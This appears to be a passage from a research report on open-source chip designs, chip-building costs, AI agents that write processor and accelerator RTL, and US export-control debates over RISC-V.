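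Engineers began the layout by repairing the RTL. Different partners had used the same names for different modules. Some of the adjustable connections between blocks worked in simulation but not in the layout tools, so engineers replaced them with fixed ones. The design had over 14 million logic cells, so the team divided it into sections, laid out each one and assembled the results. They rearranged the layout repeatedly, shrinking the chip from more than 30 square millimetres to 27.

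Meeting the clock target is a separate problem, because wires add delays that aren't known until the layout exists. The EPAC team wanted 1 GHz but set the synthesis target at 1.25 GHz to leave a margin for variation across the chip. They also moved some registers to split long calculations more evenly between cycles. By their analysis, the finished layout could run at 1,234 MHz under typical conditions but only 768 MHz in the worst case.

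Published RTL seldom contains the circuits that a factory needs to find defective chips. The usual method, scan testing, links a chip's registers into long chains. A tester shifts a known pattern into the chains, runs the chip for a cycle, then shifts the result out and compares it with the expected one. Engineers normally add the chains during synthesis and layout. EPAC has scan chains throughout and circuits that test every memory block.

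When the first chips arrive, a failure could come from the design, the package, the board or the test program. The EPAC partners built a special board and split the work between two teams. One team tested the external link while the other reached the cores through a debugging console that did not depend on the link. They first read and wrote registers, then tested the memories and caches, and then ran programs on the vector unit. After that, the chip booted Ubuntu Linux. The link carried 20 gigabytes per second in total, 40% of its theoretical maximum.

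The software can become outdated during this work. EPAC's designers started with version 0.7.1 of RISC-V's vector instructions, which was current at the time. Version 1.0 has since replaced it, and programs compiled for one do not generally run on the other. The partners wrote their own compiler support and have recently taped out a newer chip that follows version 1.0. A builder can mostly rely on existing compilers for a processor that follows a settled standard, but an accelerator with its own instructions needs its own compiler support. VTA, for example, depends on an old release of TVM.

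### Releases that come closer to a whole chip

Chipyard, Berkeley's framework, supplies much of the logic that a published design leaves out. *Flexible Vector Integration in Embedded RISC-V SoCs* (2025) lists cores, memory systems, peripherals, accelerators and the connections between them, and describes a Chipyard system that includes NVDLA. A builder who starts with Chipyard avoids much of the work Fu and colleagues had to do with the C910. Chipyard also works with Hammer, a program that runs commercial layout tools from a common set of instructions, but the builder still has to obtain those tools and the factory's PDK.

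Cheshire is a more fully specified system built around CVA6. The release includes standard interrupt controllers, the debug module, start-up code, the digital memory interface, a display output and several simple connections for storage and other devices. Its designers chose peripherals that existing Linux drivers support. The Neo chip showed that the combination works in silicon, but it contained no accelerator, and its designers used commercial layout tools and a closed TSMC process.

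Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Basilisk*, took Cheshire the rest of the way. The RTL, gate library, layout tools and PDK for their chip are all open, so an outsider can follow every step from the code to the layout. As of November 2026 it was still the largest such design that anyone had made, according to *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026). Basilisk boots Linux, but it also shows the price of doing without closed parts:

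| | Basilisk | Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Process | IHP, 130 nm | TSMC, 65 nm |
| Layout tools | Open | Commercial |
| Clock at 1.2 volts, MHz | 62 | 325 |
| Memory speed, megabytes per second | 124 | 750 |

Basilisk's link to other chips carries 62 megabits per second, about 1/400 of a single EPAC lane.

The open tools account for little of the difference in clock speed. Sauter and colleagues compared the designs by the number of gates in the slowest path, a measure that largely removes the effect of the process. Basilisk's slowest path has 51 gates, compared with 46 in a Cheshire chip laid out with commercial tools. By this measure the open tools reduce speed by about a tenth, and most of the remaining difference comes from the older process. The team had to improve the tools to get this result, and their changes to the synthesis program alone raised the estimated clock from 33 to 77 MHz. Better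 software can keep narrowing the part of the gap that comes from the tools, but not the part that comes from the 130-nanometre process.

Slice-1, released in November 2026 by the developer Fursoy, also looks like a complete system. It has an out-of-order core that can start two instructions per cycle, virtual memory, caches and enough peripherals to boot Linux, all under the Apache 2.0 licence. The project's page, *fursoy-cpu*, describes it as a design that "meets 500 MHz timing in Nangate 45nm". This figure is much weaker evidence than Neo's 325 MHz or even Basilisk's 62 MHz.

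Halfacree (2026), in *Fursoy's Slice-1 Is a Fully-Open 64-bit RISC-V Chip Design*, reports that Slice-1 is expected to run at 500 MHz, but that it had booted Linux only in simulation and had not yet run on an FPGA. Fursoy reports that eight blocks of the core met the 500 MHz target in synthesis. That result leaves out most of the delay from wires, including those between the blocks. The synthesis also used Nangate's 45-nanometre library, which is free for research and teaching but which no factory uses to make chips.

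Slice-1's speed could fall in a real layout. Basilisk dropped from 77 MHz after synthesis to 62 MHz on the chip, a loss of about a fifth, and the same loss would bring Slice-1 down to 400 MHz. That is only an illustration, since Sauter and colleagues list other small open chips with the same speed at both stages. None of this counts against Slice-1 as RTL, but it has no production record, so a builder would have to do both the verification and the physical work from the start.

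### Which gaps more code can close

Some closed parts of a finished chip could have been open. Baochip-1x is a small security chip that bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* calls "mostly-open". TSMC made it in a 22-nanometre process. According to Posch (2026), in *Baochip-1x*, it has a 350 MHz RISC-V core and 2 megabytes of on-chip working memory, and its RTL is public.

Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* lists the parts that remain closed: the bus that connects the blocks, the USB PHY, the clock multiplier, the voltage regulators, and the pads where signals enter and leave the chip. Most of these are analogue circuits for TSMC's process, but the bus is ordinary digital logic, and Cheshire has an open one that uses the same protocol. The project chose not to release its bus, whereas confidentiality agreements limited what it could say about the process. Another post on bunnie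 studios describes the same limit for a planned 22-nanometre security chip. The company behind that chip wanted to publish as much as the factory's agreements allowed, but the PDK would stay closed.

The table sorts the missing items by what it would take to supply them. The last column lists the firms that supplied the chips described above. Other firms sell equivalents of most of these parts, but switching suppliers usually requires reworking the design.

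| Missing item | What closes the gap | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard interrupt, debug and bus connections | RTL | Open code, as in Cheshire |
| Drivers and compilers | Software | Mostly open code |
| Slow memory interfaces and links | RTL | Open code, as in Cheshire |
| Fast memory interface | A supplier's licence or a new analogue design | Rambus, for Occamy |
| Fast serial link | A supplier's licence or a new analogue design | EXTOLL, for EPAC |
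| Gates and memory blocks | A licence, or an open library for an older process | Arm, for Occamy's gates; Invecas, for EPAC |
| Layout and checking tools | A licence, or open tools for older processes | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens |
| PDK and manufacturing | A factory's agreement | GlobalFoundries, for Occamy and EPAC; TSMC, for Neo and Baochip-1x |
| HBM and interposer | A supplier's agreement to sell | Micron and GlobalFoundries, for Occamy |

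Faster chips depend more on these firms. A slow chip like Basilisk needs only a factory with an open process, because its designers could write or download everything else. A chip with HBM needs the agreement of a memory maker, an interface supplier, a packaging firm and a factory with an advanced process. The interface also has to work with the factory's process and the maker's memory, so if one of the four firms refuses, the builder may have to change the others too.

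The gaps in code are becoming easier to close. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents access to Chipyard, simulators and layout tools, and had them add features to BOOM. The resulting core was faster and ran the full SPEC CPU 2006 suite, more than 25 trillion instructions, without an error. It also met or beat its limits on area and clock speed with both open and commercial PDKs. Adapting a core's interrupts or bus, as Fu and colleagues did by hand, is the same kind of task.

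Cui and colleagues could use the commercial PDKs because they already had permission. They recommend running the agents in isolated containers, partly so that an unreliable model can't read those files. An agent could try to design its own PHY, but it would still need the factory's models to simulate it and the factory's agreement to make it.

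## Estimating the skill and cost that remain

A builder who has a factory's permission and files still has to pay for engineers, tools and manufacturing. This can cost about $10,000 for a student chip on an old process or several hundred million dollars for a leading chip. Using a free core lowers the cost, and AI agents have begun to lower it further.

### Teams, time and money before AI

The cheapest way to make a chip is a shuttle run, in which many designers share one set of masks. Efabless, an American company that closed in 2025, charged about $10,000 for 10 square millimetres on SkyWater's 130-nanometre process and returned about a hundred chips. At that price, the engineers' time is the main expense unless students do the work.

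Students have made working chips this way or through similar university schemes. In Berkeley's tape-out course, students use Chipyard to assemble a chip around Rocket in one semester. One class taped out its chip, BearlyML, in Intel's 16-nanometre process. Bachelor's students at ETH Zurich built a small chip, MLEM, from Croc, the university's open teaching system, in IHP's open 130-nanometre process. In 2019 five undergraduates at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote their own 64-bit RISC-V core, NutShell, and taped it out after about four months. The 110-nanometre chip ran Linux.

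These students had experienced supervisors, prepared scripts and agreements their universities had already signed with factories. A small team starting without these would need more time, but probably not hundreds of people.

A leading chip does need hundreds of people. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say that bringing one to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months. They work for Verkor, a company that builds chip-design agents, so they have an interest in making the usual process look expensive. The cost is still plausible, because employing three hundred people for two years at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, would come to $180 million before tools, licences, computing or manufacturing.

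Krishna and colleagues attribute over half of the spending to verification, which fits Siemens' finding that verification takes roughly half of project time. Their follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), gives the cost of a set of masks for a 2-nanometre process as more than $30 million. Most first chips in Siemens' survey needed another version, so a careful builder would budget for a second set, or at least for replacing some of the masks.

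### How much of the cost a free core removes

A free core saves the work of writing its RTL and some of the work of verifying it. As a share of the whole project, the saving is roughly

saving = core's share of the logic × (RTL share of cost + verification share × reusable part)

The table divides the cost of two imaginary projects. The 50% for verification follows Krishna and colleagues, and the 10% for manufacturing is enough for one $30 million set of masks. The other shares are assumptions. The "reusable part" is the fraction of the core's verification that the builder doesn't have to repeat.

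| Share of total cost | Simple chip, 130 nm | Leading AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and RTL | 25% | 10% |
| Verification | 45% | 50% |
| Layout | 15% | 15% |
| Software | 10% | 15% |
| Masks, manufacturing and testing | 5% | 10% |

In the simple chip, the core might be 60% of the logic. If half of its verification is reusable, the saving is 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.45 × 0.5), or about 29%. In the leading AI chip, an ordinary processor core might be 10% of the logic, because most of the chip is accelerator. The saving is then 0.1 × (0.10 + 0.50 × 0.5), or 3.5%, which is $14 million of a $400 million project.

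The savings depend heavily on how much of the verification can be reused, falling to 15% and 1% if none can and rising to 42% and 6% if all of it can. An open accelerator that supplied half of the leading chip's logic would save more, about 18%, but no published accelerator comes close to supplying that much.

All these figures assume the builder would otherwise have written the core. A company that would have licensed a finished core saves only the license fee and gives up the vendor's support.

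### Processor cores that agents wrote

Design Conductor, Verkor's AI agent, built a complete core named VerCore in 12 hours. Its only instructions from a person were a 219-word document, which asked for a 32-bit, in-order core with five pipeline stages and a clock of about 1.6 GHz. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals, a compiler, the Spike simulator and open layout tools. It worked in four steps:

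1. It wrote a design proposal, then checked it by following sample instructions through the pipeline cycle by cycle.
2. It wrote each module together with a test for that module.
3. It ran whole programs on the core and on Spike, and compared the results.
4. It produced a layout, read the timing reports, and rewrote the RTL wherever a signal arrived too late.

One bug shows how the third step worked. A program jumped to a new address, so the core should have discarded the instructions it had already fetched from just after the jump. In Spike, the program's third write went to register 2, but in VerCore it went to register 5. The agent extracted the core's signals from the simulation, found that one of the instructions the core should have discarded had run, and traced the fault to the circuit that clears the pipeline.

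The finished layout met its timing at 1.48 GHz and scored 3,261 on CoreMark, or 2.2 per megahertz. That is about the same as CVA6 and three quarters of Rocket's score. However, the layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Like PLENA's design kit, it can't be used to manufacture chips. The design also leaves out the caches. The paper's title calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but the requirements omit virtual memory and interrupts, which ordinary Linux needs, and the programs the agent ran were much simpler.

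Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, did similar work alone on one workstation, with a public model and a $200-a-month subscription. Four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes and used $9.80 worth of tokens. They produced two simple 32-bit cores with layouts for SkyWater's real 130-nanometre process at 100 MHz, and two faster layouts for ASAP7. All passed the 40 standard instruction tests, as RTL and as finished gates. The 130-nanometre layouts are closer to being manufacturable than VerCore is, although Hsu does not report having had them made.

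*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a single developer who reached tape-out by directing a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends. The developer started with empty code repositories in July and five weeks later had a chain of mathematically checked designs, from the application down to a small chip, which went to a community shuttle run. Comparable chains of proof used to take expert teams years. The paper doesn't report how well the chip works.

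These are all small designs. *LACE* (2026), which presents a system in which agents add new instructions to existing RISC-V cores, argues that no language-model method can yet generate a whole processor "with high success rates". One reason it gives is that a core such as CV32E40P takes up more than 243,000 tokens, too many for a model that can read 128,000 at once. That is a weak objection to agents that open files as needed, and Krishna and colleagues report no particular trouble with millions of lines of code. The point about success rates is stronger, because a single finished core doesn't show how many attempts would fail.

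### Accelerators in days

By May 2026 Verkor had rebuilt its agent around newer models, which it says can handle tasks 80 times as large. The new version spent 80 hours on VerTQ, an accelerator that compresses a language model's KV cache to less than a quarter of its size and calculates attention on the compressed data. The agent started from Google's paper on the compression method and an existing software version. Krishna and colleagues knew of no earlier hardware for this method, so the agent is very unlikely to have copied a design.

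VerTQ has 5,129 floating-point units and meets its timing at 125 MHz in a layout for a large FPGA. However, Verkor tested it in simulation and left the connection to a physical FPGA for later. The largest test ran all 36 layers of a 4-billion-parameter model on only 64 tokens of text, because Verkor had too few simulation servers for more. The test could therefore have missed an error that builds up over a long text. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a 16-nanometre chip would occupy 5.7 square millimetres.

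In *Redwood* (Architect Labs, 2026), two human architects wrote a specification for an accelerator. An AI system then produced the RTL, tests, formal proofs and software in under two weeks, and the tests covered at least 95% of every block. The accelerator also runs on hardware, in a low-power FPGA version that handles Llama and Qwen models with several billion parameters.

The speed claims for Redwood are projections. Architect Labs expects a version in Samsung's 8-nanometre process to have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, at a little over half the power. The Nvidia figures are measurements, but nobody has made the Samsung chip. One online summary of the paper wrongly calls the comparison "measured silicon". The more useful result for a builder is that the system could change the specification, repeat the verification and reload the hardware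 in under 48 hours.

### OpenAI's chip

Jalapeño, the first chip from OpenAI, one of the world's richest AI companies, is the only agent-assisted design here with confirmed results in silicon. It runs finished models rather than training them. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that the chip had gone from design to production in nine months, with help from the company's own models. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that this halved the usual development time.

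The nine months probably don't cover the whole project. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account, says the company was using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025, well over a year before the announcement. The typical schedule of 18 to 36 months may also be counted from an earlier starting point, so the real speed-up is hard to judge.

The same report gives more exact results for parts of the chip. OpenAI's models redesigned a multiplier to take up 15% less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. Similar changes reduced the area of logic gates by about 13% in Jalapeño's vector units and 10% in its matrix units, and tests of the finished chip confirmed them. In work for AMD, the models improved blocks of a leading graphics processor by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, speed and area. OpenAI estimates that this took under five months instead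 of about a year. Some of the changes are in a design that AMD recently sent for manufacture.

OpenAI also used its models, including GPT-6 Astra, to improve RISC-V cores and to design a new one from a specification. Of OpenAI's results, this work is the closest to what an outside builder would do, but all the evidence from fabricated chips comes from Jalapeño.

The table shows how far each design has got.

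| Design | Furthest stage | Made by agents |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore | Simulation, and a layout for an academic process model | Whole core |
| Hsu's cores | Simulation, and layouts for a real 130 nm process and an academic model | Whole cores |
| VerTQ | Simulation, and a layout for an FPGA | Whole accelerator |
| Redwood | Running on an FPGA, in a low-power version | Everything below the specification |
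| The one-person chip | Tape-out | Design and proofs, under one person's direction |
| Jalapeño | Silicon | Improvements to some blocks |

Agents do a smaller share of the work in the bottom rows of the table. Nobody has yet shown a large, fast chip in silicon that agents designed from start to finish. The reports of a whole core in 12 hours and a leading chip in nine months are separate claims, though they are easy to conflate.

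### How often agents succeed

Companies tend to publish their successes, but AIChipBench, the benchmark behind the 4-tokens-per-second decoder, also counts failures. In it, Wang and colleagues report 9,136 attempts by four agents, two running Anthropic's models (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5) and two running OpenAI's (Sol 5.6 and Astra 6).

In most tasks, an agent must write RTL for a decoder, a circuit that runs a language model one token at a time. A software reference fixes every rounding decision, so each step has exactly one right answer. The agent can simulate its design, synthesise it for an FPGA, and run public tests until it submits the design or reaches a limit on time, tool calls or output. The evaluators then freeze the RTL, test it with new weights, new text, memory delays and resets, and reject it if they find a single mismatch.

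Other tasks start from a correct decoder. The agent has to make it at least 5% faster with at most 2% more logic, and every test must still pass. An agent's overall score is the product of its average success rates on the two kinds of task.

| Agent | Correct decoders, average over 12 tasks | Improved decoders, average over 4 tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 52% | 48% | 25.0 |
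| Sol 5.6 | 62% | 39% | 24.5 |
| Astra 6 | 52% | 32% | 16.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 57% | 29% | 16.5 |

An agent that succeeded half the time at both jobs would score 25, so a score of 25 doesn't mean that three quarters of the designs failed. The first column matters most to anyone who wants a working decoder, and it shows that the agents succeed more often than not.

Making a correct design faster was risky. In 571 of 1,536 attempts, the agent started with a correct decoder and ended without one. A builder could return to the original and lose only time, but would need tests good enough to detect the failure. When attempts succeeded, the median speed gain was between 12% and 17%, depending on the agent.

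### Errors that appear several words later

Most of the difficulty lay in the state a decoder stores between tokens, most importantly the KV cache. Wang and colleagues built a small faulty decoder to show why. Its cache saved each result as soon as it was ready, even if the next circuit was too busy to accept it, then saved it again on the following cycle because it was still waiting. By the second token, the cache's entry count was four instead of two. The decoder's scores for possible next words stayed correct until the fifth token, and its choice of word stayed correct until the sixth, so a test that compared only the first five words would have missed the fault.

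Agents did much better when the tests pointed to the error. On three of the tasks, Wang and colleagues varied what the agents could see after a failed test:

| What a failed test reported | Accepted designs, of 384 attempts | Agent-hours per accepted design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs only | 144 | 13.4 |
| Also that some stored value was wrong | 208 | not given here |
| The first wrong stored value and its location | 295 | 6.5 |

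Better information doubled the success rate without any change to the models, but someone has to supply that information. In AIChipBench, engineers wrote the exact reference, decided which stored values to check, and built a correct decoder for each task to prove the task was possible. A builder with a new design would have to do this work or trust an agent to do it.

Even these tests were too weak. Wang and colleagues took 69 accepted designs and tested each on 32 new sequences. Forty-five of the designs failed at least once within the 32 tokens that the original tests had required. Only nine of the 85 failing sequences involved new text alone. The others added memory delays, a reset after earlier use, or a cache that already held data, all of which are routine in a real machine.

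The 45 designs were nearly right, with 96% of all sequences exact. On an FPGA, the builder could correct the faults and reload the design. A custom chip might need a new tape-out if its decoder corrupts its memory whenever a delay comes at the wrong moment. The engineers' own reference designs stayed exact throughout, which suggests that the standard was achievable and that the agents' designs and the acceptance tests were at fault.

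### Starting from a working design

AIChipBench is also the best available test of how much an existing design helps an agent. Agents using four of the language models attempted the decoder from two starting points. One was a scaffold, a working accelerator that they had to adapt. The other provided only interfaces (declarations of what each module connects to), some arithmetic components and the test equipment.

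| Language model | Accepted, from scaffold | Accepted, from interfaces | Lines added, from scaffold | Lines added, from interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 56% | 26% | 2,311 | 34,300 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 32% | 2,178 | 27,625 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48% | 32% | 2,280 | 27,896 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66% | 40% | 1,670 | 21,384 |

The line counts are medians for accepted designs. Across all twelve tasks, the medians range from 1,382 to 2,311 lines with a scaffold and from 6,154 to 34,300 without one. The 6,154-line median is for a much smaller four-layer decoder, which agents built from interfaces in about 80% of attempts. So agents can write a small accelerator quite reliably without a scaffold, and the job is hard because of the size of the larger designs.

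Across the four full-sized models, 58% of attempts succeeded with a scaffold and 34% without. The agents without a scaffold, which started from interfaces, had longer time limits, for example 30 hours instead of 18. On Gemma 4 E4B and Llama 3.2 3B, an accepted design took 17 to 38 agent-hours with a scaffold and 54 to 184 without. Each agent needed 2.5 to 6.8 times as long without the scaffold.

That is a large difference in effort, but it may not add much to the bill. Hsu's runs cost about $4 per hour. At ten times that rate, the worst case of 184 hours would cost about $7,000, which is less than the Efabless shuttle run. Commercial tools and servers would add to this. More than half of the failed attempts from interfaces stopped because they reached a limit, so a builder willing to spend more could probably raise the success rate.

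Repeating the task helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because some combinations of agent and task are persistently hard. Five independent attempts from interfaces would give an 87% chance of at least one accepted design. But when agents tried each of 16 adaptation tasks three times, all three attempts failed in 11 of the 64 combinations, compared with about four expected by chance. An accepted design may also still contain the kind of fault found on regrading.

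The comparison probably overstates what today's open accelerators would contribute. AIChipBench's scaffold was already a language-model accelerator and had 85% to 88% as many lines as the finished reference design. Gemmini and NVDLA would be much less convenient starting points for the same job because both lack parts that a language model needs. PLENA would be a closer match, if its licence permits this use.

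### Do agents make open designs more useful or unnecessary?

There is good evidence that agents make open designs more useful. They can adapt someone else's RTL, as Fu and colleagues did by hand on the C910 and Cui and colleagues' agents did on BOOM. Verkor's agent started from Corundum, an open design for network hardware, and added circuits that sum numbers as they pass through a switch, which speeds up the training of large models on many chips. The agent tested the result in simulation with about 23,000 packets. The instructions for this job were much more detailed than those for the accelerator, so an expert had already done some of the thinking.

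Whether agents make open designs unnecessary depends on the size of the design. Agents have nearly made them unnecessary for small 32-bit cores. If an agent can write such a core for a few dollars, a free download saves almost nothing on the RTL, and the first term in the cost formula above is close to zero. The verification is still valuable, because Rocket has been through years of use and many tape-outs, which a newly written core has not.

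At the scale of a full accelerator, a suitable working design still raises the success rate and saves most of the agents' time. This advantage will probably shrink, because a builder can base the next design on an earlier successful attempt, even if nobody has published one. The reference decoder for one of AIChipBench's models began as a submission from an AI model, and an engineer changed only 70 lines of it.

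Agents that start "from scratch" also depend on open work. VerCore's tests relied on Spike, Hsu's relied on Berkeley's instruction tests, and both projects used open layout tools. Some people in the industry told Verkor that the models had probably seen open RISC-V cores during training, which would have made the task easier. Krishna and colleagues call this objection "specious". They may be right about VerTQ, which had no known predecessor, but a five-stage RISC-V core is among the most common student exercises. If the models did learn from published cores, removing those cores from the internet now would barely change what the models can do.

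Tools that contain engineers' knowledge help agents in a similar way. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that wrote RTL directly with agents that wrote C++ for a commercial program that translates it into RTL. Over eleven tasks, the designs made with the translator were 2.3 times as fast on average. When the agents then refined the translator's RTL by hand, the average rose to 2.6 times.

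In one task, which was to remove overlapping boxes from an object detector's output, an agent used two short commands to have the translator build a circuit that read 256 boxes at once. When the same agent wrote RTL directly, its circuit handled 32 boxes at once in one part and 8 in another, and took about 15 times as many clock cycles. The translator's circuit was faster but less efficient, because it used about 22 times as much logic. Ding and colleagues limited each design to 60% of the FPGA instead of holding area equal, and ran each experiment once. The translator also helped the weaker of the two models more. Across six tasks, that model's speed-up was 40% of the stronger model's when both wrote RTL and 95% when both used the translator.

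### The skills that neither supplies

The first is deciding what to build and describing it precisely. Krishna and colleagues found that they had to set a maximum average number of clock cycles per instruction for VerCore, because otherwise the agent sometimes produced a much slower core that met every other requirement. The agent also made mistakes that an experienced designer would avoid. For example, it assumed that fewer lines of RTL meant a faster circuit, an error it eventually corrected using its timing reports. The later version of the agent needed less guidance, but its makers still described the interfaces, number formats and target clock for VerTQ, and two architects specified Redwood.

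The skill of judging whether a design is finished is harder to replace, because someone has to decide what the tests should cover before an expensive tape-out. Wang and colleagues planted 48 faults in otherwise correct designs to check their own evaluators. The public tests caught three, and the complete set caught 43, missing five. An engineer who knows where such faults tend to go unnoticed is very valuable at this stage, and a builder without that experience can't easily tell a good set of tests from a poor one.

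Fast memory interfaces, packaging and the factory's permission lie outside RTL and still come from specialist firms. OpenAI worked with Broadcom despite having some of the best models in the world and a very large budget. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specific knowledge. TSMC makes the chip in its 3-nanometre process, as TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes. A smaller builder would need similar partners and have much less to offer them.

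The cost table allows a rough estimate of what would remain if agents removed the whole cost of architecture, RTL and layout, and half the cost of verification. The simple chip would cost 63% less and the leading AI chip 50% less. A $400 million project would still cost $200 million, most of it for the remaining verification, the software and the manufacturing. Agents would presumably reduce the cost of software too, since they write software more reliably than RTL, but they can't make masks cheaper.

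Agents can't do much about the factory's schedule either. Manufacturing and testing took a year of the EPAC project, and would have taken as long even if agents had finished the layout overnight. Agents could help write test programs and interpret the results, but if the chip didn't start, someone would still have to examine the new board at a bench to find out why.

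## Judging what open designs mean for rules on chips

People who agree on how much a free chip design helps a builder can still disagree about what it means for rules on AI chips, partly because they use "open" for the RISC-V instruction set, for cores such as Rocket, and for accelerators such as Gemmini. The political dispute has been almost entirely about RISC-V, but the proposed governance features are meant for accelerators.

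### The case that open designs weaken controls

In November 2023, members of the House Select Committee on China (2023) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that China was using RISC-V to undermine US export controls. Western companies own the other leading instruction sets, so a Chinese firm needs a licence to build on one, and governments can block that licence. RISC-V needs no licence. The lawmakers gave the example of Biren, a Chinese AI chip company that was reportedly working with RISC-V. Biren is on the US Entity List, so exporters need permission to supply it with American technology. The lawmakers also cited a report that China accounted for half of the RISC-V chips shipped in 2022.

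Some US lawmakers wanted Americans to obtain an export licence before working with China on RISC-V. They also wanted the United States and its allies to continue developing it together while denying China the benefits, which is hard to reconcile with a standard that anyone can download. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China "is abusing RISC-V to get around US dominance" of chip-design rights, according to HotHardware's *RISC-V Issues Open Standards Warning As US Lawmakers Mull Restrictions*.

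The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Understanding “RISC-y Business”*, explains why someone who understands open technology might still want to restrict it, though he does not endorse doing so. Open technology gives every competitor a common base. When that base stays close to the cutting edge, the whole field advances faster, but the leaders have less of an advantage. That is a good trade-off in calm times, but a country that fears a war with a rival of similar strength may prefer slower progress and a wider lead.

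The strength of this argument depends on how close open designs are to the cutting edge. Open cores are fairly close, since Kunminghu is perhaps 15% to 25% slower than the best closed Chinese RISC-V cores. Open accelerators are far behind, with Rubin's peak 8-bit rate at about 2,850 times Occamy's. Mitchell's reasoning therefore gives lawmakers some cause to worry about open processors but much less cause to worry about open AI chips, the kind of chip the export controls target.

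Calista Redmond, then chief executive of RISC-V International, replied in April 2024 that RISC-V is a standard like Ethernet and that companies compete over what they build with it. She argued that limiting Americans' participation would only reduce their influence over the standard. She is right about the instruction set, though her reply doesn't cover published cores. A restriction on Americans wouldn't take those cores away from China either, since XiangShan and the C910 are Chinese and CVA6 began in Switzerland.

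Biren is a weak example too. An AI chip can contain RISC-V cores without relying on them for AI work, as Nvidia's do.

In April 2024, the Commerce Department told the 18 signatories that it was "working to review potential risks", according to a Reuters story carried by Communications Today. The South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of open-source RISC-V chip technology* reports that the department also said it would act carefully to avoid harming American companies in RISC-V groups.

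In September 2025 Senator Mark Warner (2025) raised the matter with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He praised open technology more warmly than the 2023 letter had, but he worried about who governs it. He wrote that Chinese firms, including Huawei and Phytium, which are both on the Entity List, held nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board. He urged the Bureau to consider applying its "deemed export" power to American firms' contributions to projects that Entity List companies help run. That power treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. As of early December 2026, the Bureau does not appear to have issued any rule aimed at RISC-V.

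### The case that factories and memory are the scarce inputs

Jacob Feldgoise of CSET answered the 2023 letter two months later. He wrote that RISC-V "doesn't present a threat, yet", because AI chips typically use instruction sets that their makers develop in-house. A free instruction set for ordinary processors is little help in designing those chips. He wrote "yet" because the threat could come later. The Bureau does not intend to relax its performance threshold, so ordinary processors will probably cross it as they improve. RISC-V would then help Chinese firms design chips that the controls are supposed to deny them.

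Open processors are far below the performance threshold in the US export rules. The rules score a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security set the main threshold for data-centre chips at a TPP of 4,800.

| Design | Calculation | TPP |
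|---|---|---|
| CVA6 with a 16-lane Ara vector unit, at 1 GHz | 0.128 × 16 | 2 |
| Gemmini, 16 by 16 array at 1 GHz | 0.51 × 8 | 4 |
| NVDLA, full version at 1 GHz | 4.1 × 8 | 33 |
| Occamy | 6.1 × 8 | 49 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 |

Occamy, the most powerful manufactured open design in this report, scores about 1% of the threshold. A server chip with 64 copies of the CVA6 and Ara pair would score about 130. An engineer could enlarge one of these designs enough to be useful for training large models, but the resulting chip would cross the threshold like any other, because the score doesn't depend on who wrote the RTL.

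Feldgoise also thought restrictions could backfire. China cares enough about RISC-V to continue without American engineers, who would lose their say in the standard. Start-ups might move abroad, and larger American firms might return to a proprietary instruction set that suits them less well. TechCentral reported that Redmond had already warned that splitting the standard would lead to "a world of incompatible solutions".

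Export controls have disrupted standards work before. After the United States added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, American companies grew unsure what they could lawfully discuss in meetings that a listed firm attended, and some stopped contributing. Standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) describes this history and three rounds of loosening, in 2020, 2022 and July 2024. The last round came eight months after the House letter and went in the opposite direction. It lets companies release low-level technology for standards work even to firms on the Entity List, because the Bureau judged that losing leadership in standards was the greater danger.

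The Bureau's job is to restrict exports, so it had little reason to exaggerate this harm, and its conclusion deserves some weight. But its evidence is fairly thin, because it relied on nine relevant public comments on its 2022 rule and on talks with industry and other agencies, and did not measure how much influence American companies had lost.

If chip design isn't scarce, rules are better applied to the inputs that are scarce. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed flexHEGs, call AI accelerators a "natural node" for governance because few companies can supply them and a frontier model needs huge numbers of them. The open designs support this view, since even Occamy depended on outside firms for its memory and manufacturing.

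That scarcity may not last, because China is trying to make its own advanced chips and memory. The more it succeeds, the more a good design will be worth to it. A bottleneck is also useful only if the companies that form it know whom they are supplying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes "persistent efforts" to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. CSET's argument is still the most convincing of the three for today's AI chips, but it depends on how well access to the factories is restricted.

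### The case that open designs help

Petrie and colleagues want more open hardware, at least for the processor that can switch an accelerator off. Suppose an American company sold China a sealed accelerator containing a closed processor of this kind. China would have to take the company's word that the processor did nothing else. If the design were public, Chinese engineers could look for a hidden spying function or an undisclosed off switch, and American engineers could check a Chinese chip in the same way.

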